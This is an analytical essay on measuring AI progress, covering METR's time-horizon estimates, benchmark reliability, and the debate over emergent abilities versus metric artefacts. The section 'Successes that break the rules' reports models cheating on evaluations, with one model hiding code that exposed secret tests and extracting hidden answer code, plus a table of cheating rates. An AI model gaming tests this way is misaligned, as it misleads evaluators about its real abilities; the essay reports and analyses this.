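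METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It changed the estimates for individual models, in minutes, as follows:

| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
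| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

With the new tasks, estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The measured speed of the trend therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks.

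The choice of starting date matters even more. On the 1.1 tasks, the doubling time is 197 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 2019 trend uses the old estimates for the earliest models. Doubling every 197 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, and doubling every 89 days means growth of about 17 times a year. The shorter doubling times for later starting dates are consistent with progress speeding up when reasoning models arrived, as Epoch AI found in its acceleration study.

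### Errors in the human times

By early 2026 the leading models could do most of METR's tasks, and the estimates became very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but two months later considered that forecast much too low. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

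The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that the standard analysis treats each human time as exact and ignores people's failed attempts. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

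The doubling time is much more stable, and moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, and the line on the chart would move up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same. But an error that differs between short and long tasks would change the slope. ErnestScribbler raises one such possibility, which cannot be confirmed or ruled out from METR's public data. If METR's strongest professionals worked on its hardest tasks, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth in horizons would be faster than the chart shows.

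Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, concludes that the logarithm of human time is a good guide to AI difficulty overall, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. If 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for a model than two-minute tasks, a small gain in ability would look like sudden progress, because the model's time horizon would jump across that whole range.

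### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, adds more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

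The two figures are consistent with the earlier ones. A 40-hour week is about 4.4 doublings above o3's 110 minutes. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so each doubling took about 3.7 months. The reported doubling time of 110 days also lies between the two recent rates from Time Horizon 1.1. The fast trend has therefore continued for most of another year, with no sign in these figures that it has sped up again.

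Most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. If METR's experts misjudged short and long tasks by the same factor, the trend would still hold, as in the reanalysis above. But few people have been timed on week-long programming tasks, and experts may well misjudge these by a larger factor than hour-long ones. It is much safer to conclude that horizons are growing quickly than that the current horizon is 40 hours.

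METR also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports on coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

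The evaluation designs had nevertheless improved. METR rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is for competent work and METR requires more than that before adopting an evaluation. Such ratings also can't show how steadily the models improved, because a model could get better every month and keep the same rating until it reached the next threshold, just as exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum that is nearly right.

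Judgment tasks are usually scored against other people's opinions. METR (2026) included two contrasting tasks among the five in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model where the fastest training time wins. The other, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, draws on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people have rated. More computing power can settle a doubtful result in the speedrun, but not a disagreement between two philosophers.

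Faisal quotes Matt Putz of METR, who told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". METR has few of them, and Putz expects trends to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Choosing a research direction takes this kind of judgment, so the shortfall is relevant to how much AI can speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that question directly.

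### Successes that break the rules

A long task gives an agent many chances to pass without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

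How evaluators score runs in which an agent cheats can determine its measured time horizon. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 40 honest successes, 20 successes by cheating and 40 failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes those runs. Its 50% time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks in the first case, longer in the second and equal to their length in the third. METR found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on this choice and on how much of the cheating METR detected. It also believes prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats.

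Cheating rates vary enormously between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) in early December, with results from 25 scenarios:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI, the developer of GPT-5.6 Sol, also made the best model in the table, and two Google models are almost 55 points apart, so models from the same company don't seem to cheat at consistent rates. These rates can't correct METR's horizons, because how often a model cheats depends on the task and on whether cheating is possible. They do show that two agents with equal raw success rates may differ greatly in how often they succeeded without cheating.

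### Maintainers, long projects and repeated play

Even when an agent completes a task without cheating, the result may be of little use to the person who asked for it. SWE-bench Verified gives full credit to any change that passes the tests, but a project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the software. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is graded holistically instead of automatically. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which makes coding agents, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it into the shared code. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on this benchmark, the best result in its comparison.

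The FrontierCode score is about 45 points below an earlier Claude model's score on SWE-bench Verified, but the two benchmarks use different problems, so the gap does not measure how much passing code a maintainer would reject. FrontierCode does leave room to distinguish between good models, and it measures something closer to what an employer would want to know.

Other tests give agents far more time. In MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, an agent can work alone for weeks to rebuild a real program from scratch, and some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines. The best model had scored 56% by July, according to Mantell and Stewart. EdgeBench scores agents over 12 to 72 hours of work. Scores taken at several points in a long run can show whether an agent keeps improving its work or does most of what it can in the first hour, which a single final score would not reveal.

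Most benchmarks also treat every attempt as the agent's first, whereas an employee is expected to do a job better the tenth time. Epoch's EBR-bench tests whether models improve with practice by having them play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, repeatedly. When Epoch launched it in July 2026, Mantell and Stewart saw little evidence that models learned from experience. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that by December, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 had become the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

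This is one of the quickest reversals on any test of general ability, and it involved a weakness that Epoch had called one of the biggest open questions about AI. Calling it emergent in the 2022 sense would be premature, because the new models differ from the old ones in training as well as size. The game also suits an agent in one respect, because it shows the consequences of a decision within the same session. A scientist may wait years to learn whether a research project was a good idea, and gets very few such lessons in a career.

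### Forecasts against professionals

Forecasting contests have an advantage over every test described so far because nobody knows the answers when the contestants submit theirs. A model can't have memorised next month's election result or find it in a hidden answer file. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

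AFP (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI systems also took the first two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. A contest with one winner is weaker evidence than the team comparison because luck plays a large part in who finishes first, but the two results agree.

These results complicate the idea that models are good at checkable work and poor at judgment. Forecasting takes a good deal of judgment, because the forecaster has to decide which evidence matters and how far to trust it. But like programming, it has a clear question and, eventually, a definite answer. Models may therefore have less trouble with judgment itself than with work where nobody has said exactly what a good result would be. Designing a useful evaluation is work of that kind, because part of the job is deciding what to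 measure.

### Reliability above 50%

A worker who fails half the time is of limited use unless failure does little harm and is easy to notice. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons. To measure those, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. If they do, models would reach high reliability at a given task length later than they reach 50%, but it is unclear how much later.

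One simple model gives an answer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether agents fail at a constant rate, in the way that radioactive atoms decay. If they do, the probability of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of only 35 minutes.

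The simplest form of the model, which gives every task the same failure rate, does not match how agents fail. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had the same risk of a random failure, GPT-5 would have passed all six attempts on fewer than one task in ten. Much of the failure therefore depends on the task. Users who repeat the same kind of work can learn which jobs to hand over, but someone with an unfamiliar job has no past results to go by, and trying again may not help.

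Data from inside the AI companies suggest that reliable horizons on ordinary work are far shorter than benchmarks imply. Newsroom America reports that, in the week of METR's update, OpenAI said its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original collection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates 80% horizons on such work from internal data that OpenAI and Google had published. Faisal gives the results as about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam's estimates from the same models' benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

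METR did not directly measure either side of this comparison. Naam, an author and investor, converted ECI scores into time horizons, and he acknowledges the objection that the ECI may be the wrong starting point. He also considers the objection that some of the tasks employees give an agent may be impossible. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five is impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon. Impossible tasks could account for a large part of the gap at 80% and a smaller part at 50%. Naam estimates that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which impossible tasks would not explain unless employees now assign them more often.

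## The scaling curves that suggested sudden new abilities

The scores of finished agents can't isolate the effect of size, so the case for sudden abilities rests on older, simpler evidence. Between 2020 and 2022, several developers trained families of language models, using roughly the same method for each size, and researchers plotted the models' test scores against parameters or training compute. On some tests, the resulting scaling curve stayed flat at low scores and then rose sharply.

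### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports how these models did on ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each. OpenAI used few-shot prompts, which include a few solved examples, and counted only exact matches as correct. The largest model got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. Memorisation explains little of this, since OpenAI found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training text. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was trying to calculate the answers.

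Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that accuracy on three-digit addition was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The Anthropic team contrasted this curve with the scaling laws for loss. Developers could forecast a larger model's average loss, which made it less risky to invest in one, but they could not predict which tasks the model would be able to do. The researchers compared this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a single day.

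Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of programs that solved a given problem grew very little at smaller sizes, then rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion.

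The programming example is weak evidence of a sudden new ability, because a score that doubles when the model doubles in size is growing in proportion to size. Scaling curves usually plot size on a logarithmic axis, where proportional growth looks flat for a long time and then steep. Even the rise from 8% to 80% in addition is a tenfold gain from a model 13 times larger. Addition scores did grow faster than model size earlier, between the models under 6 billion parameters and the one with 13 billion.

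Early results also suggested gradual progress beneath the flat part of such curves. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that the loss on correct arithmetic answers fell smoothly as models grew. The researchers also asked GPT-3 models who the first and second presidents of the United States were. The smallest models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest got both right. The loss improved smoothly while the answers went through what the researchers called "phases of learning".

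### BIG-bench and its two measures

With BIG-bench, researchers could look for jumps across many tasks at once. It is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks, from unscrambling words to answering questions in Persian, and its organisers compared models of many sizes on them. They summarised each task's curve with two measures. *Linearity* is high when scores improve steadily with scale, and *breakthroughness* is high when most of the improvement comes in a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues give the formula for breakthroughness:

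B = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The sign is negative if the lowest-scoring model is larger than the highest-scoring one.

Berti and colleagues give an example in which four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Dividing the range of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives a B of 8.5. If the four models had improved in equal steps, B would be 3. But B also depends on the number of models. Eight models that improve in equal steps have a B of 7, nearly as high as the four with the obvious jump.

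Tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech, identifying chemical elements and doing a modified form of arithmetic. The organisers noticed that such jumps disappeared under metrics that gave partial credit, and Schaeffer and colleagues later developed this observation into a general argument.

### The 2022 survey of emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues gathered these and other results into one survey later in 2022, without training new models. On a scaling curve, an ability that met their definition, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, showed up as scores near random up to some scale and well above random after it. They also counted a prompting or training method as emergent if it did nothing, or did harm, until the model was large enough. Their main examples of prompted tasks came from five families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and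 DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Some of the thresholds they listed are:

| Ability or method | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4–5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
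| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Training to write out steps in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Instruction tuning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

The highest compute threshold in the table is about 28,000 times the lowest, so abilities did not all appear at one critical size. A model at the threshold for a task can still do poorly on it. GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, the listed threshold for three-digit arithmetic, got only 8% of the additions right. GPT-3's flat curve on TruthfulQA partly reflects the test's design, because its creators chose questions adversarially against GPT-3.

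Two of the survey's authors also sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent, 58 as having smoothly rising scores and 45 as ones on which no model beat chance. The other 40 fit none of these groups, some because they had too few questions. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, which surprised the authors because some of the earliest examples had come from arithmetic. The sorting involved judgment. For example, the task on chemical elements had high breakthroughness in the BIG-bench study but is on the survey's list of smooth tasks.

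### Methods that helped only large models

In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model writes out its own steps before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight such examples and used them on most of their sets of math word problems. The method raised scores only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with examples that gave only the answer.

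Prompting models to write out their reasoning steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. On problems that needed only one step, the method barely helped or lowered scores. To check whether large models were reaching right answers by chance, the researchers read 50 correct solutions by LaMDA's 137-billion-parameter version and found sound reasoning in 48. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, its score stayed about the same as with ordinary prompting, so extra computation alone did not explain the gain.

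Instruction tuning showed a similar pattern. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Google researchers instruction-tuned models of five sizes on about 40 tasks and tested them on other kinds of tasks. The training substantially improved the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but harmed those with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning the training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for following instructions in general.

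Other writers soon turned these results into a rule. *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), a survey from that December, reports that chain-of-thought prompting brings no gain below 100 billion parameters, though it also suggests that the quality of the training data may matter. The rule was already too strict, because Wei and colleagues list a gain for PaLM at 62 billion parameters on StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. Public accounts also gave different compute thresholds. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a summary by two of the survey's authors, puts the threshold for grade-school mathematics at 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the survey's figure.

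### The Word in Context case

The Word in Context test (WiC) tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4%, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that several rewordings of the task didn't help.

OpenAI suggested that the architecture might be the cause. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of a word can't use the text that comes after it. A bidirectional model uses the text on both sides, which may help it compare two sentences. OpenAI proposed training a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3.

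Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, also failed at its largest size. Google's later model, PaLM, improved to well above chance between its 62-billion- and 540-billion-parameter versions, without switching to a bidirectional design. Wei and colleagues gave this as a historical example of why failure in today's largest model is poor evidence that a larger one will fail too.

The case shows that left-to-right processing was not an absolute barrier, but OpenAI's diagnosis could still be right, because a bidirectional model might have succeeded with much less compute. BERT-Large, a much smaller bidirectional model, had already scored 69.6% on WiC after further training on the task. Some small models could therefore already do WiC, and the ability that emerged at 540 billion parameters was specifically a left-to-right model's ability to do it from a prompt.

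### Why the thresholds move

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" did not claim that any ability requires a particular scale. It expected better data and training methods to lower the thresholds, and cited evidence that this was already happening. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, even though both had more parameters and used more training compute. The paper suggested that this might be because PaLM's training data had a larger share of code and multilingual text, or because PaLM split numbers into single digits.

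The model size needed for instruction tuning fell especially fast. Sanh and colleagues soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people rated the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model above those of much larger models.

Wei and colleagues also measured the LaMDA models' loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks. The loss fell with scale even among models that scored close to random, so these models were improving in a way that the ordinary scores did not show. On the three tasks where the model writes out its answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply.

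On the three multiple-choice tasks, the falling loss is harder to interpret because it fell for the wrong options as well as the right one. The two separated only at larger scales, where accuracy rose. Before that point, the models' probabilities became less extreme, but the models did not get much better at distinguishing the right option from the wrong ones. The authors concluded that loss did not explain why the scores jumped or allow them to predict where.

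### How much the curves can show

Many of the curves have few points, often with a large gap before the last one. The survey includes four sizes each of Gopher and Chinchilla, and three of PaLM. The largest Gopher model used 43 times as much compute as the next largest. With no models in between, the chart cannot show whether Gopher's MMLU score jumped or climbed steadily across that gap. A steady climb would mean a gain of about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute, which few people would call sudden.

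Each point also represents a single training run. In later experiments, runs that differed only in their random seed could end up on opposite sides of a jump, so a curve with one run per model size may look sharp or smooth partly by chance.

Larger models often differed from smaller ones in more than size. Google trained LaMDA's 8-billion-parameter version on 132 billion tokens and its 68-billion-parameter version on 292 billion. The larger version is the listed threshold for both chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning. GPT-3's sizes are easier to compare because each was trained on 300 billion tokens, but compute still rose with parameters. Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. On 42 of the 67 emergent BIG-bench tasks, no model beat chance until PaLM, which differed from earlier families in its data and design.

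Small models have since done well on the task that started the discussion. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested simple addition in base models that had no special training in arithmetic. Llama 3 8B got 100% right, OLMo 2 7B 99% and Gemma 2 9B 98.5%. The tests are not identical to OpenAI's, but GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got only about half of two-digit additions right. GPT-3's curve therefore did not measure the minimum number of parameters needed for arithmetic.

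These newer models have few parameters but used a lot of training compute. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 6.5 trillion training tokens to match the compute of the largest GPT-3, and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3. The success of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is therefore consistent with a compute threshold, but not with a parameter threshold.

A much larger comparison found no sharp thresholds. As Berti and colleagues report, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of thousands of open models on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Scores changed gradually with size, sometimes rising and falling, and on the easier benchmarks the gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. This is good evidence against the idea that an ability appears at the same size in all models, but weaker evidence against jumps within a single model family, because pooling families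 that jump at different sizes would produce a gradual curve.

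## The argument that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the BIG-bench organisers' remark about partial credit into a general argument that a score can jump even while the models improve smoothly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer, a Stanford graduate student, had the idea during a lecture on emergent abilities, when he noticed that many of the examples relied on a few specific ways of scoring. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

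### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument has five steps:

1. As models grow, their loss per token falls smoothly.
2. The probability of getting a token right therefore rises smoothly too.
3. Some metrics turn this steady rise into a score that barely moves at first and then climbs quickly.
4. Small tests hide the start of the climb, because they cannot distinguish a very low score from zero. If there are few large models, the chart also hides the shape of the rest.
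5. A score can therefore jump although nothing sudden has happened in the models.

To illustrate this, the paper assumes that the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that the loss falls as N grows. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, the probability of getting it right is

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Suppose the correct answer has L tokens (L stands for length here, not loss), and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

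exact match ≈ p^L

expected wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

The number of wrong tokens is close to the token edit distance, which also counts missing and extra tokens. The two metrics behave as follows for a five-token answer. The model sizes assume α = −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration.

| p | Relative model size | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
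| 0.5 | 5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 230 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 2,800 | 86% | 0.15 |

When p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the model gets 1.5 more tokens right on average, but its exact-match score goes up by only three points. When p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, it gets one more token right on average, and its exact-match score goes up by 42 points.

A model with p = 0.2 writes the whole answer correctly about once in 3,100 attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero 97% of the time, and a researcher may conclude that it can't do the task. If the tokens are digits, though, its chance of writing a correct answer is about 30 times that of random guessing. Even if a larger model doubles p to 0.4, it will still score zero on the same test more than a third of the time.

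### What the formula implies about model size

In a 2024 interview about Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, Miranda said that the formula produces sharp jumps even for one-token answers, and that longer answers should make them worse. On the usual charts, which have a logarithmic size axis, longer answers delay the rise without making it steeper. Exact match on L tokens is exp(−L(N/c)^α), so a larger model can exactly offset a longer answer. With α = −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to do as well on five tokens as on one, so the five-token curve is the one-token curve shifted to the right.

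If a model gets each token right with probability p, the expected share of wrong tokens is 1 − p, which depends only on the one-token curve. Switching from exact match to edit distance therefore shows improvement in smaller models, where researchers had previously seen a flat line.

The formula can also reproduce GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition, from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. An α of about −0.93 fits both scores, whatever the length of the answers, and implies a score of 0.002% for the 2.7-billion-parameter version. Ganguli and colleagues reported under 1% for models of that size, so one smooth curve can account for the jump. This is weak confirmation, though, because a formula with two adjustable constants can fit almost any two points.

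This value of α is also about 12 times as large as the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for general text. If the loss on these sums had fallen only at the general rate, accuracy would have risen from 8% to about 13%. The argument therefore holds only if the loss on arithmetic falls smoothly but much faster than the loss on ordinary text, which a scaling law for all text cannot show.

In *Some intuitions about large language models*, Wei, the lead author of the 2022 survey of emergent abilities, treats the overall loss as a weighted average over a huge number of tasks. When the loss falls from 4 to 3, the model's grammar may already be perfect while its mathematics improves a lot. The average can therefore fall smoothly even if the model improves suddenly on a single task, provided that task makes up a small part of the text.

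### Thresholds in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice grade needs a separate explanation because the model only has to choose one option. The grade on a question changes when the right option becomes more probable than every other option, and smaller changes in probability have no effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which each model has a hidden continuous score and the test measures the probability that this score exceeds a threshold.

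Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares sudden jumps in benchmark scores to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. As the athlete steadily improves, the chance of clearing the hurdle follows an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory. The curve is steeper when the athlete's jumps vary less. If the average jump grows from 90 to 110 centimetres and single jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from 2% to 98%. With a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, it rises only from 25% to 75%.

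A threshold alone does not make a curve sharp. A multiple-choice benchmark will show a jump only if models cross the threshold on many of its questions at about the same size. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the average score will rise gradually, even though each question is graded all or nothing.

### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their argument on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement looked gradual. Since they changed only the metric, the difference between the two curves cannot come from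 the models.

They then generated more test questions and found that all four models scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

Berti and colleagues object that some of the edit-distance curves are irregular, and that the chart with the extra questions has a logarithmic accuracy axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no larger than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. They argue that accuracy still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, which most people would call a jump. The logarithmic axis makes it easy to see that small models score above zero, but this test does not show that the gain under exact match was gradual.

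Berti and colleagues also point out that the paper compares its formula with the data only "qualitatively", without error bounds or statistical tests. A stricter comparison would have been difficult with only four models. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and much of the rise occurs between those two models.

### The meta-analysis of BIG-bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not re-score most other models because neither the models nor their outputs were public. Instead, they looked for jumps under each metric in the published BIG-bench results, using the breakthroughness formula, which they called the "emergence score". Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most five showed possible emergence.

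Because a high score only suggests emergence, they also used labels that Wei had assigned by hand. The labeled jumps appeared under four metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. They argue that if emergence were a property of the models and tasks, it should appear under all reasonable metrics.

Berti and colleagues criticise the cutoff for the emergence score, which they give as 100. In their example, the scores of four models end with a leap from 20% to 90%, but the emergence score is only 8.5. On a percentage scale, a curve can pass 100 only if its median step is less than one point, so a strict cutoff will miss many curves that look like jumps. However, the hand-labelled results do not depend on a cutoff, and they support the same conclusion.

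The emergence score also tends to be higher for metrics with a floor. Its formula divides by the median step, so if the smaller models all score exactly zero, the divisor may be zero and the result infinite. Exact match often gives such rows of zeros and graded metrics rarely do, so part of the pattern follows from the formula.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use multiple-choice grade or exact match as their preferred metric. If most do, most jumps will appear under those two metrics even if the metrics don't cause the jumps.

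The published list of jumps is also less varied than its length suggests. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* takes 51 of its entries from the subjects of a single exam, MMLU. For 44 of those subjects, nearly a third of the full list, the ability first appears in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and the next smaller model had only 7 billion parameters.

Chance could also explain some jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues note that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, although they put the number at around a million. If one in a thousand of the 88,000 looked like a jump by accident, there would be 88 false cases.

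Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test by comparing two metrics on the same tasks and models. They chose tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score. Berti and colleagues count three tasks in this test and say that one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, had not shown a jump under multiple-choice grade either.

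A model's Brier score can improve merely because its probabilities become less extreme, even if its answers get no better. Wei and colleagues had seen LaMDA's probabilities become less extreme before its accuracy rose. If that happened here, the smooth curve shows that the models' outputs changed gradually, but not that the models were gradually learning the task.

### Creating jumps in image models

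In the remaining test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried instead to create sudden abilities by making the metrics harsher. They used vision models, where researchers had not reported such abilities and the usual metrics are more gradual.

The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, in a range of sizes. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

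They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. On sets of ten, a network with 80% accuracy on single images scores 11%, one with 95% accuracy scores 60%, and one with 99% accuracy scores 90%. The jump looked even sharper when they tested only a few network sizes.

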